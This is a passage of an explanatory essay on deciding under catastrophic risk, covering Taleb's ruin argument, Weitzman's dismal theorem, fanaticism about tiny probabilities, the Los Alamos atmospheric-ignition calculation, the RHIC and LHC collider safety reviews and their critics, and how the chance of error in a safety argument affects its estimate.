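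All these rules also assume that the table is complete. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Grant and Quiggin, who think the case for precaution arises when people understand one option well and the other depends on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only the known risks will make the unfamiliar option look better than it is. The table then needs a third column for outcomes nobody has thought of, with a negative number in the row for proceeding. It is not obvious that most surprises are unpleasant, though, since lasers came to be used in eye surgery, which the physicists who built the first ones did not foresee.

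### Repeated chances of ruin

The table describes a single decision, but people often take the same kind of risk many times. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. The chance of surviving n independent attempts is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of ruin at some point is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.001 and people make 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. After 5,000 attempts it is more than 99%. Yet each attempt looks excellent on its own, because its expected value with the payoffs in the table is 98.9.

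Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base their version of precaution on how repeated risks of ruin add up. A gambler who loses his whole fortune can't return to the table, however good his next bet would have been. People who find it reasonable to take a small risk of ruin once have the same reason to take it again, and if they keep taking it, they are eventually ruined. The paper concludes that people should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

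Taleb and his colleagues also make an argument that applies to a single attempt. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so destruction that lasts forever is an infinite harm. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which outweighs every finite benefit. In the table, the −1,000 becomes minus infinity and the break-even probability falls to zero.

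Taleb and colleagues limit the argument to systemic harm, which can spread through a whole system. If every possible death counted as ruin, the argument would rule out even crossing the road. A pedestrian's death in traffic is a local harm because it does not cause other pedestrians to die, whereas a new virus can pass from person to person until it has reached every country.

They connect this with two kinds of probability distribution. Body weight has thin tails because no one weighs as much as ten average adults, so a single person hardly affects the total weight of a crowd. Wealth has fat tails, and one person can own more than the poorest two billion combined. Thin-tailed harm comes from many small events, and people can learn from the record. But when harm has fat tails, one event can do more damage than all the others combined, and it may not have happened yet. Connections between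 places make the tails fatter. After two decades of data that seemed to show stability, banks had become so interdependent by 2008 that failures spread through the financial system.

The paper requires near-certainty of safety only where harm is both fat-tailed and systemic. It leaves small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because an accident would be local and engineers have studied the danger extensively. It would severely limit genetically modified crops because they can cross with wild plants and people eat them worldwide.

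The conclusion about crops goes further than the argument supports. A harm has to spread to be systemic, but many things, such as dandelions, spread without causing ruin. Taleb and his colleagues argue that nobody can rule out a modified maize plant ending farming or human life, but they do not describe how it could.

This exposes a weakness in the ruin argument, which needs p to be above zero. If p is exactly zero, a million attempts are as safe as one. But nobody can prove that p is zero for anything, even scratching one's nose, which might conceivably set off a chain of events that ends in disaster. Taleb and colleagues reply that nature has gone through trillions of small variations without ending life on Earth, so people can treat the chance as zero in practice. That is a good answer for scratching one's nose, but a new technology has no such record, so everything new that might have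 global effects remains suspect.

The arithmetic also assumes that p stays the same. If engineers learn from each attempt and halve p every time, from 0.001 to 0.0005 and so on, the total chance of ruin stays below 0.002, however often they try. Repeated risks add up to near-certain ruin only if people fail to reduce them fast enough.

Another objection is that a halt may itself risk ruin, much as Sunstein argued that strong precaution forbids a ban as well as a release. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, banning an untested rocket because it might fail catastrophically would not be cautious. Both options would then have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses would not show which is better.

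Taleb and colleagues discuss a milder form of this objection, that the world risks famine without modified crops. They compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They argue that hunger comes mostly from bad economic and agricultural policy, and that there are less dangerous remedies. They also advise removing a source of danger, as a halt does, instead of adding a new intervention to counteract it, because every intervention has unforeseen effects.

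The reply works when there is another remedy, but not when the technology is the only defence against an existing threat. In that case it makes sense to choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin. If a vaccine programme had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin but removed a 1 in 500 chance of ruin from a plague, people should go ahead with it. But this comparison requires the probabilities that the ruin argument was supposed to do without.

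### Losses with no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion without first assuming that any loss is infinite. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) starts from climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. From 22 published studies, he estimated about a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C and about a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. To allow for gases that thawing soils would release, he kept these probabilities but raised the temperatures to 10°C and 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", and scientists have since narrowed the range. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged climate sensitivity very likely to be between 2°C and 5°C.

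His general point does not depend on the figures. Scientists have to estimate how variable the climate is from limited data, nearly all of it from ordinary conditions. They may have underestimated the variability, and an honest forecast has to include that possibility. Including it gives the forecast a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme result falls more slowly than exponentially as the result gets worse. More data helps, but scientists can learn little from it about conditions that nobody has observed.

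Suppose that, instead of one loss of 1,000, the payoff table included a 1% chance of losing 1,000, a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000, a 0.01% chance of losing 100,000, and so on. Each possibility is ten times as bad as the one before and a tenth as likely, so each lowers the expected value by 10. The chance that the technology is safe is still nearly 99%, which contributes about +99. An analyst who stops after nine of these possibilities finds that proceeding is worth about +9. Adding the tenth, a chance of one in a hundred billion, makes the value negative, and because the list has no end, the expected loss has no limit. If the probabilities fell much faster, as they do with a thin tail, the analyst could ignore everything after the first few possibilities with little error.

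In Weitzman's model, the expected benefit of one more unit of future consumption can become infinite, because people in a ruined world would value it so highly. Taken literally, this would mean giving up almost everything today to leave them a little more. Weitzman instead limited the loss by assigning a value to the survival of civilization, much as governments assign a value to a statistical life when they decide how much to spend on road safety. The results then depend heavily on that value, which is unknown but presumably very large.

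Economists call the result the dismal theorem. Nordhaus (2010) points out that it holds only with fat tails and strong aversion to risk. Both conditions are hard to check, because nobody can observe how often civilizations collapse at 15°C of warming, and we can learn little from surveys about everyday gambles about how people would value a loaf of bread in a ruined world. The infinity also disappears if losses have a limit, as they surely do if the worst that can happen is that everybody dies.

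Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the formal details. Those ideas survive the criticism. A finite limit stops the sum from growing forever, but if the limit is high, the unlikely extremes can still outweigh everything else. A cost-benefit study that leaves out these extremes may give precise estimates for only the least important part of the problem.

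### Tiny chances of enormous loss

Taking the extremes seriously has the awkward consequence that a far-fetched threat can justify a halt. Suppose a stranger tells a phone company that its next model will wake a demon who will torture trillions of people. The company's directors think this is almost certainly false, but they can't give it a probability of exactly zero. With the gain of 100 in the table, even a one-in-a-billion chance justifies a halt if the loss is above about 100 billion. If the directors think the chance is lower, the stranger can claim more victims until a halt is justified again.

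Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets such tiny probabilities determine the choice. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines fanaticism in terms of gains: however small a probability is, some prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than getting a good outcome for certain. The same definition works for losses.

It is hard to avoid fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. A 90% chance of losing 10,000 seems worse than a certain loss of 1,000, and an 81% chance of losing 100,000 seems worse again. After 100 such steps, the chance of any loss is only about 1 in 38,000, but the loss is unimaginably large. If every step made things worse, the final gamble must be worse than losing 1,000 for certain.

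*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, presents the argument as a choice among three problems. People can accept the conclusion, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. They can deny that every step makes things worse, which is timidity, the view that at some point a slight fall in the probability makes up for any increase in the loss, no matter how great. Or they can deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

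In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton chooses a kind of timidity by proposing to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He takes the idea from Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in the early eighteenth century for the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. Treating the probability of a long run of tails as zero explains why, and doing the same for the demon lets the phone company continue its work.

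A threshold causes trouble when people take a risk repeatedly. If laboratories ignore any chance of disaster below 1 in 1,000, and each of 10,000 experiments has a chance of 1 in 2,000, the total chance of disaster is above 99%. The threshold has to apply to the whole series, but then somebody has to decide which experiments the series includes. It is also unclear how specifically to describe a single disaster. A 1 in 100 chance of a reactor fire is well above the threshold, but an engineer could divide it into a thousand more specific fires, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, and ignore them all.

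Barrington (2022) also notes, in *Deontological decision theory*, that someone who assigns a possibility zero probability must do so in every decision where it matters, and so will refuse any bet on it, however generous. The same person would not spend a penny to prevent an extinction whose probability was just below the threshold for being treated as zero. But a chance too small to justify halting a technology can still be large enough to justify a cheap safety check.

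Gardiner's fourth condition offers another way to dismiss the demon, because it requires a threat to be credible, however probable or improbable it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bioethicist David Resnik similarly thinks a threat needs scientific arguments in its favour, such as a precedent or a fit with what scientists already know, though he allows that a plausible threat may still be extremely unlikely. The demon fails this test no matter how many victims we imagine.

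This is a better filter than a number alone because it responds to evidence, but it gives no guidance on how to handle a threat that passes it and is still very improbable. If an experiment had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, the expected number of deaths would be eight, not counting people who might have been born later. Physicists faced this kind of problem when they put upper bounds on the chance that a particle collider would destroy the planet.

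## What did physicists do when an experiment might have destroyed the Earth?

During the Second World War, the physicists building the first atomic bombs wondered whether an explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. In 1999, other physicists considered whether a particle collider, a machine that smashes atomic nuclei or smaller particles together, might make something that would swallow the Earth. Both times they concluded that there was no real danger, and the experiments went ahead. Their calculations survive, and people still dispute how much risk they were entitled to take.

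### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The first atomic bombs released energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), the physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that the heat might make hydrogen in the air and water fuse. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, also releases energy, so it might heat the surrounding air enough to keep going until the whole atmosphere had burned. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller raised this worry with colleagues, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was appalled. He said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting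 the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

The air could burn only if fusion released energy faster than the air lost it. Fusion in air would die out for the same reason a damp log does, because heat would escape faster than the reaction supplied it. Nitrogen was the main concern because it makes up nearly four-fifths of the air and its nuclei react more readily than those of oxygen. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when the gas is hot enough for them to collide very fast. The energy released by fusion heats nearby nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons. The electrons emit this energy as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it.

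Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in LA-602, a secret report completed at Los Alamos in August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that every reaction would release as much energy as the most energetic likely reaction. Even so, they found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", and the fire could spread only if this ratio fell below 1. It shrank as the air got hotter, to roughly 2 at over 100 billion degrees.

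A factor of 2 is a thin margin when everyone's life is at stake, but no bomb could have come near that temperature. It would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, since fast particles would escape from a smaller one before giving up their energy. On the report's figures, this would take the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into heating the air, and at most 1% of it would. The bomb in the first test, code-named Trinity, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. If a fire had started anyway, it would have begun to lose energy even faster after spreading a few hundred metres, because the radiation would have taken more energy from the hot electrons on its way out. (Physicists call this inverse Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton.)

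Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident on the last page of their report. They allowed for a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive fallout. Because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

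The report came thirteen months after the Trinity test, not about six months before it, as Hackaday states. Physicists had certainly studied the problem earlier, but it is unclear whether they had worked through the same argument. Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because physicists' conclusions had then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make it look safe by comparison. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at the Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way. For the oceans to burn, they would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite it.

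### Compton's three in a million

Some people say the bomb's makers calculated a chance of just under three in a million that they would destroy the world. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traces the figure to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in the *American Weekly* on 8 March 1959, fourteen years after the test. She reported that Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance was greater than three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower.

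The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. LA-602 gives no probability of disaster and no way to work one out, since its safety factor is a ratio of energies. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the number, and Bethe replied through another physicist that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the figure, because Compton seems never to have corrected Buck's account. Compton's silence is weak evidence, but he had a strong reason to deny the story if it was false.

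The three-in-a-million figure is therefore useless as an estimate of the danger, though it may show roughly how much danger Compton would have accepted. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity, so the need to build a bomb before the Nazis did, which might have made that risk seem tolerable, no longer applied.

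### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. According to the legal scholar Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), some people feared that RHIC would make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* that this was not credible, but he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might make strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter. He thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible" either, but the press took up the story. Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the dangers. They later published a revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues).

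A black hole forms when matter is packed so tightly that even light cannot escape. According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), the energy of two gold nuclei colliding at RHIC would have to fit within a radius of 10⁻³⁴ femtometres to form one, while a single gold nucleus has a radius of 7 femtometres. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that, even on very generous assumptions, gravity in such a collision could reach only 10⁻²² on a scale where a black hole forms at 1.

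Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change of empty space into a more stable state. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it, and then it suddenly turns to ice. If space is like that, a violent enough collision might trigger the change, which would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Strangelets worried the reviewers most. Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would also contain many of a third kind, strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. That would make the strangelet positive, but it could then capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that if a strangelet absorbed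 the whole Earth this way, the result would be a ball about 100 metres in radius.

For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, and even tiny lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest. The lumps would also need a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely, particularly the last. Strangelets are cold and dense, and the collisions are so hot that physicists compared making a strangelet in them to making an ice cube in a furnace.

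They also estimated the odds by extrapolating from experiments at lower energies. There, each extra proton or neutron that sticks to a growing clump multiplies its probability by about 0.02. They took a further factor of 0.2 for each strange quark. For a strangelet that weighs as much as 20 protons and contains 22 strange quarks, starting from a pair of particles that forms easily, the probability per collision is

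0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making even one such strangelet would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

### Has nature already run the experiment?

Nobody has seen a strangelet, so the reviewers also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some with far more energy than any collider can supply, and they have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and one another for billions of years. If N natural collisions have caused no disaster, the chance of any one collision causing a disaster is unlikely to be much more than 1 in N.

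The cosmic-ray argument works well for vacuum decay. Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe from which the effects would have reached us by now. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. For nuclei as heavy as gold, which are rarer in cosmic rays, Jaffe and colleagues raised the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

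Physicists used the Moon as evidence about the danger from strangelets because it has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it. Over five billion years, iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times. The Moon is still rock, so apparently none of these collisions made a strangelet that consumed it.

But a strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would keep moving forwards at nearly the speed of light and break up when it hit other nuclei. In RHIC, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so their motions cancel out and a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. Dar and colleagues calculated that one moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light would have a fair chance of stopping intact in the surrounding metal or concrete. If collisions make only strangelets that move slowly relative to the midpoint between the two nuclei, the Moon's survival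 is not evidence that RHIC is safe.

They found a closer match in deep space, where two cosmic rays of similar energy occasionally collide head-on. Strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into new stars. Let p be the chance that one collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. On their figures, a star like the Sun would sweep up about 10¹⁶ × p of them as it formed, and each could make it explode. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae (exploding stars) per thousand years. Astronomers would notice if strangelets caused even half as many again, and for them not to do so, p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions then give

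10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10⁻⁸

or 2 in 100 million over ten years. If strangelets consumed stars slowly, with no explosion to notice, the limit would be 2 in a million.

The supernova argument also has a gap. A strangelet might survive the roughly ten-millionth of a second it needs to stop and start growing near RHIC, but still decay long before the gas around it formed a star. Kent (2000) pointed out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the limits depend on such details. Jaffe and his colleagues, who had corresponded with Kent, accepted that contrived assumptions could evade both the Moon argument and the supernova argument. They replied that these assumptions would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely, and that nobody can set a limit at all if "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions" are allowed.

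### Black holes and dense stars

Similar fears arose about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, which mainly collides protons. CERN, the European laboratory that built it, asked five physicists for a new safety review. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the collider's two largest detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime, so by the review's figures the Earth had already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun had undergone about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe together about 10³¹.

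Einstein's theory of gravity implies that the LHC cannot make black holes, because gravity between the colliding particles is far too weak. But in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is much stronger over very short distances. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), also by Johnson, points out that advances in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's earlier dismissal of black holes. Ellis and his colleagues therefore had to consider what would happen if the LHC made one.

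Physicists expected any black hole made by the LHC to vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking had shown that black holes should give off radiation and shrink, and nearly all physicists accept this, though nobody has observed it. The review also argues separately that if particles can create a tiny black hole by colliding, it should be able to decay back into such particles. If both arguments were wrong, the black hole could survive, and its speed would matter as it did for strangelets. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move very fast. The Earth would stop it if it had an electric charge, but if it were neutral it could pass straight through. One made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

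White dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, close this gap. A neutron star packs more than the mass of the Sun into a ball about 20 kilometres wide, which makes it dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano calculated how quickly a trapped black hole could grow, choosing assumptions that favoured growth. If space-time has seven or more dimensions, the black hole would take billions of years to harm the Earth. If space-time has only five or six, the black hole would grow faster, but black holes made by cosmic rays would then have visibly affected dense stars. Astronomers still see old white dwarfs and neutron stars, so the Earth is safe in either case.

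The LHC would also collide lead nuclei for part of each year, at about 30 times the energy of RHIC's beams. Head-on cosmic-ray collisions at that energy are much rarer, so Dar and colleagues had warned in 1999 that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller. Their upper limit on the risk would rise from 2 in 100 million to about 1 in 1,000. They advised physicists to look for better arguments before the machine started. By 2008 Ellis and colleagues had several years of RHIC results, and these matched a simple model of how such collisions produce particles. According to the model, the LHC would make strangelets even less often than RHIC, if it made any at all.

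### How small is small enough?

None of these calculations shows what chance of destroying the Earth would be acceptable. Kent complained that nobody seemed to have examined that question seriously, although physicists had called their limits safe. He suggested multiplying each limit by the number of people alive, which was then about six billion. For the main supernova limit this gives

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

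A risk at that limit would therefore carry the same expected number of deaths as an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Kent thought nobody would have authorized such an experiment. The table shows the same calculation for the other RHIC limits. "Gold" stands for all nuclei of about that weight, and the lower energy is that of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

| Evidence | Highest chance of disaster it allows over ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
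|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron at the lower energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, "gold" hitting iron at the lower energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, "gold" hitting iron at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| Supernovae, if strangelets destroy stars quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, if strangelets destroy stars slowly | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

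The more closely the collisions on the Moon resemble those in RHIC, the weaker the limit becomes. The reviewers preferred the first row because theory suggested that lower energies were better for making strangelets and that iron would produce them nearly as well as gold. Their choice was sensible, but it makes the reassuring figure depend partly on the theory it was supposed to test.

Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar and his colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their own limit, one disaster would be expected over that time, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven report had described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

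Kent later guessed at the reasoning behind this claim. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving them all would be essentially zero. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster, but not against a much less likely one. If the chance at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have met one such strangelet on average, and would have had a 37% chance of meeting none.

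After Kent's criticism, the authors removed the reassuring phrases and said they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable. Kent found the revision scientifically adequate. But he understood that the American government had based its approval of RHIC partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

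The physicists had two replies. Álvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the supernova limit, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His objection was fair if he meant that nobody should expect 120 deaths, since the limit is an upper bound on the risk and not an estimate of it. Similarly, a doctor who gives a drug to 300 people and sees no side effects can conclude that it probably harms fewer than 1 in 100, but it may harm no one. Kent agreed that the true risk was probably zero. But he was asking whether the limit would be reassuring on its own, and to answer that, it makes sense to suppose that the risk is as high as the limit allows.

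Jaffe and his colleagues gave the better reply that their case had never depended on the limits. They relied on the theory, in which several independent arguments would all have to fail before anything could go wrong. Kent deliberately left the theory aside, so his figure of 120 deaths shows only that the evidence from nature was not enough by itself, not that RHIC was dangerous. The decision therefore depended on how far one could trust the physicists' theory.

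Kent also suggested a standard based on British rules for nuclear waste, which required the annual risk of an event that would typically kill a handful of people to be below about one in a million. Scaled up from five deaths to six billion, this limit becomes about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. He thought it should be nearer 10⁻²² if future generations count as well and humanity might otherwise last a billion years.

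One objection is that these figures leave out the possible benefits of the research, such as a discovery that saves many lives. Kent accepted this in part, but answered that benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible, which is what physicists had claimed it was. Others proposed that a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which is perhaps one in a billion per year. Kent replied that a factory that killed 10,000 people a year would not be acceptable just because far more people die of natural causes.

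His standard may be too strict, since hardly any safety argument could justify a figure like 10⁻²². But he was right that the laboratories should have chosen and defended a limit on acceptable risk before they saw their results. He also thought that more theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could have considerably reduced the upper bounds on the risk. That would have delayed RHIC, but its experiments would have been just as useful to physicists a year or two later.

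### Who may accept a risk for everyone?

In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had written to *Scientific American* about black holes at RHIC, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the LHC. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the United States had paid for only a small part of the machine and did not control it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. Neither court held a trial on whether the collider was safe.

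A trial would have been difficult to judge. Courts usually decide whether to halt something by comparing the harm of halting it with the harm of letting it continue. By that test, anyone could stop an experiment by claiming that it might destroy the Earth. The judge could defer to experts instead, but nearly all of them would be physicists who want the results. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson argues that courts can still review such disputes meaningfully when the science is too difficult for them. For example, a judge who could not check a calculation about neutron stars could still ask who chose the reviewers and whether anyone independent had checked their work. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 LHC review worked at CERN, and one of them was Mangano, whose calculations were central to the case. That would be a good reason to ask for another opinion, though it doesn't make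 the review wrong.

Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* examines research by the American government, where the law largely lets agencies judge whether their own experiments are safe enough. This is reasonable when an accident could harm only the laboratory's staff, who know about the danger and can resign. But a collider that might destroy the Earth puts everyone at risk. CERN answers to its member states, most of them European, but such an accident would also have killed farmers in Kenya, whom nobody had consulted.

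Asking everyone is impossible, and requiring everyone to agree would give each person a veto. That requirement would not settle the matter in favour of a halt either, because some people would refuse to consent to a halt. Governments already impose small risks on people without asking each of them, for instance by letting airliners fly over their houses. But those people can complain, vote or move away, and after a crash the survivors can claim compensation. If the Earth were destroyed, nobody would be left to compensate, and the people who would have been born later could never have been asked.

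Kent proposed that society should agree on how much risk is acceptable before anyone plans a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should join the debate. This would prevent a laboratory from calculating a risk first and then declaring it acceptable, though it would not amount to everyone's consent. The proposal would have been harder to apply to the atomic bomb, because the project was secret and its leaders could not consult the public.

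At least one physicist outside the bomb project objected. In early 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test, Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that he feared the explosion might ignite the sea. Bridgman, who would soon win a Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics. But he thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider, and he warned that the public might turn against science if it learned how casually scientists had treated the danger. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, and the underwater test took place that July.

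## How far can a calculation of safety be trusted?

A physicist's estimate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening holds only if she used the right theory, left nothing important out of her model and did the sums correctly. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) found that when a calculated risk is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the calculation can matter far more than the calculated risk itself. Their main example was the collider reviews.

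### Adding the chance of a mistake

Let X mean that the disaster happens, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the probability of disaster has two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other if the first is true. Applying this to each part gives

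P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "if". A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Even a proof that disaster is impossible only sets that one number to zero.

Suppose a report claims a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. We also think disaster unlikely even if there is a flaw, and put that at one in a thousand too. Then

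P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the second part. If the disaster did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. Improving the claim from one in a billion to one in a trillion would therefore make almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped to write the LHC's safety review, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of the physics behind the number.

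The correction matters much less when the claimed risk is large. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001%, but only turns 10% into 10.001%. A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than estimated, which is a reasonable concern when the estimate is 50%. But an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall, so almost any correction raises it. By the same logic, an argument that disaster is nearly certain becomes weaker once we allow for mistakes.

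### How often do scientists get it wrong?

Ord and his colleagues began with retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large database of biomedical research. One statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions followed honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

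People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get a dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, although a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures are a rough guide at best, because physicists reviewing a collider have more time to check their work than a nurse on a ward, and a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion. But small chances of error add up in a long argument. If each of the roughly 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' supernova argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. That is far higher than the annual risk they calculated, which was below 2 in a billion.

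A calculation can also be wrong when its arithmetic is right, if the theory behind it is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, when it is about 4.5 billion. His theory left out radioactivity, which keeps the Earth warm, because nobody yet knew about it.

In other cases scientists know the theory but apply it badly. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and assumed lithium-7 would contribute very little. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, which produced more tritium and made the blast much bigger. Nielsen (2026),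 in *Which Future?*, puts the number of people seriously exposed to radiation at more than a thousand. A fisherman on a Japanese boat died, and people still dispute how many others did.

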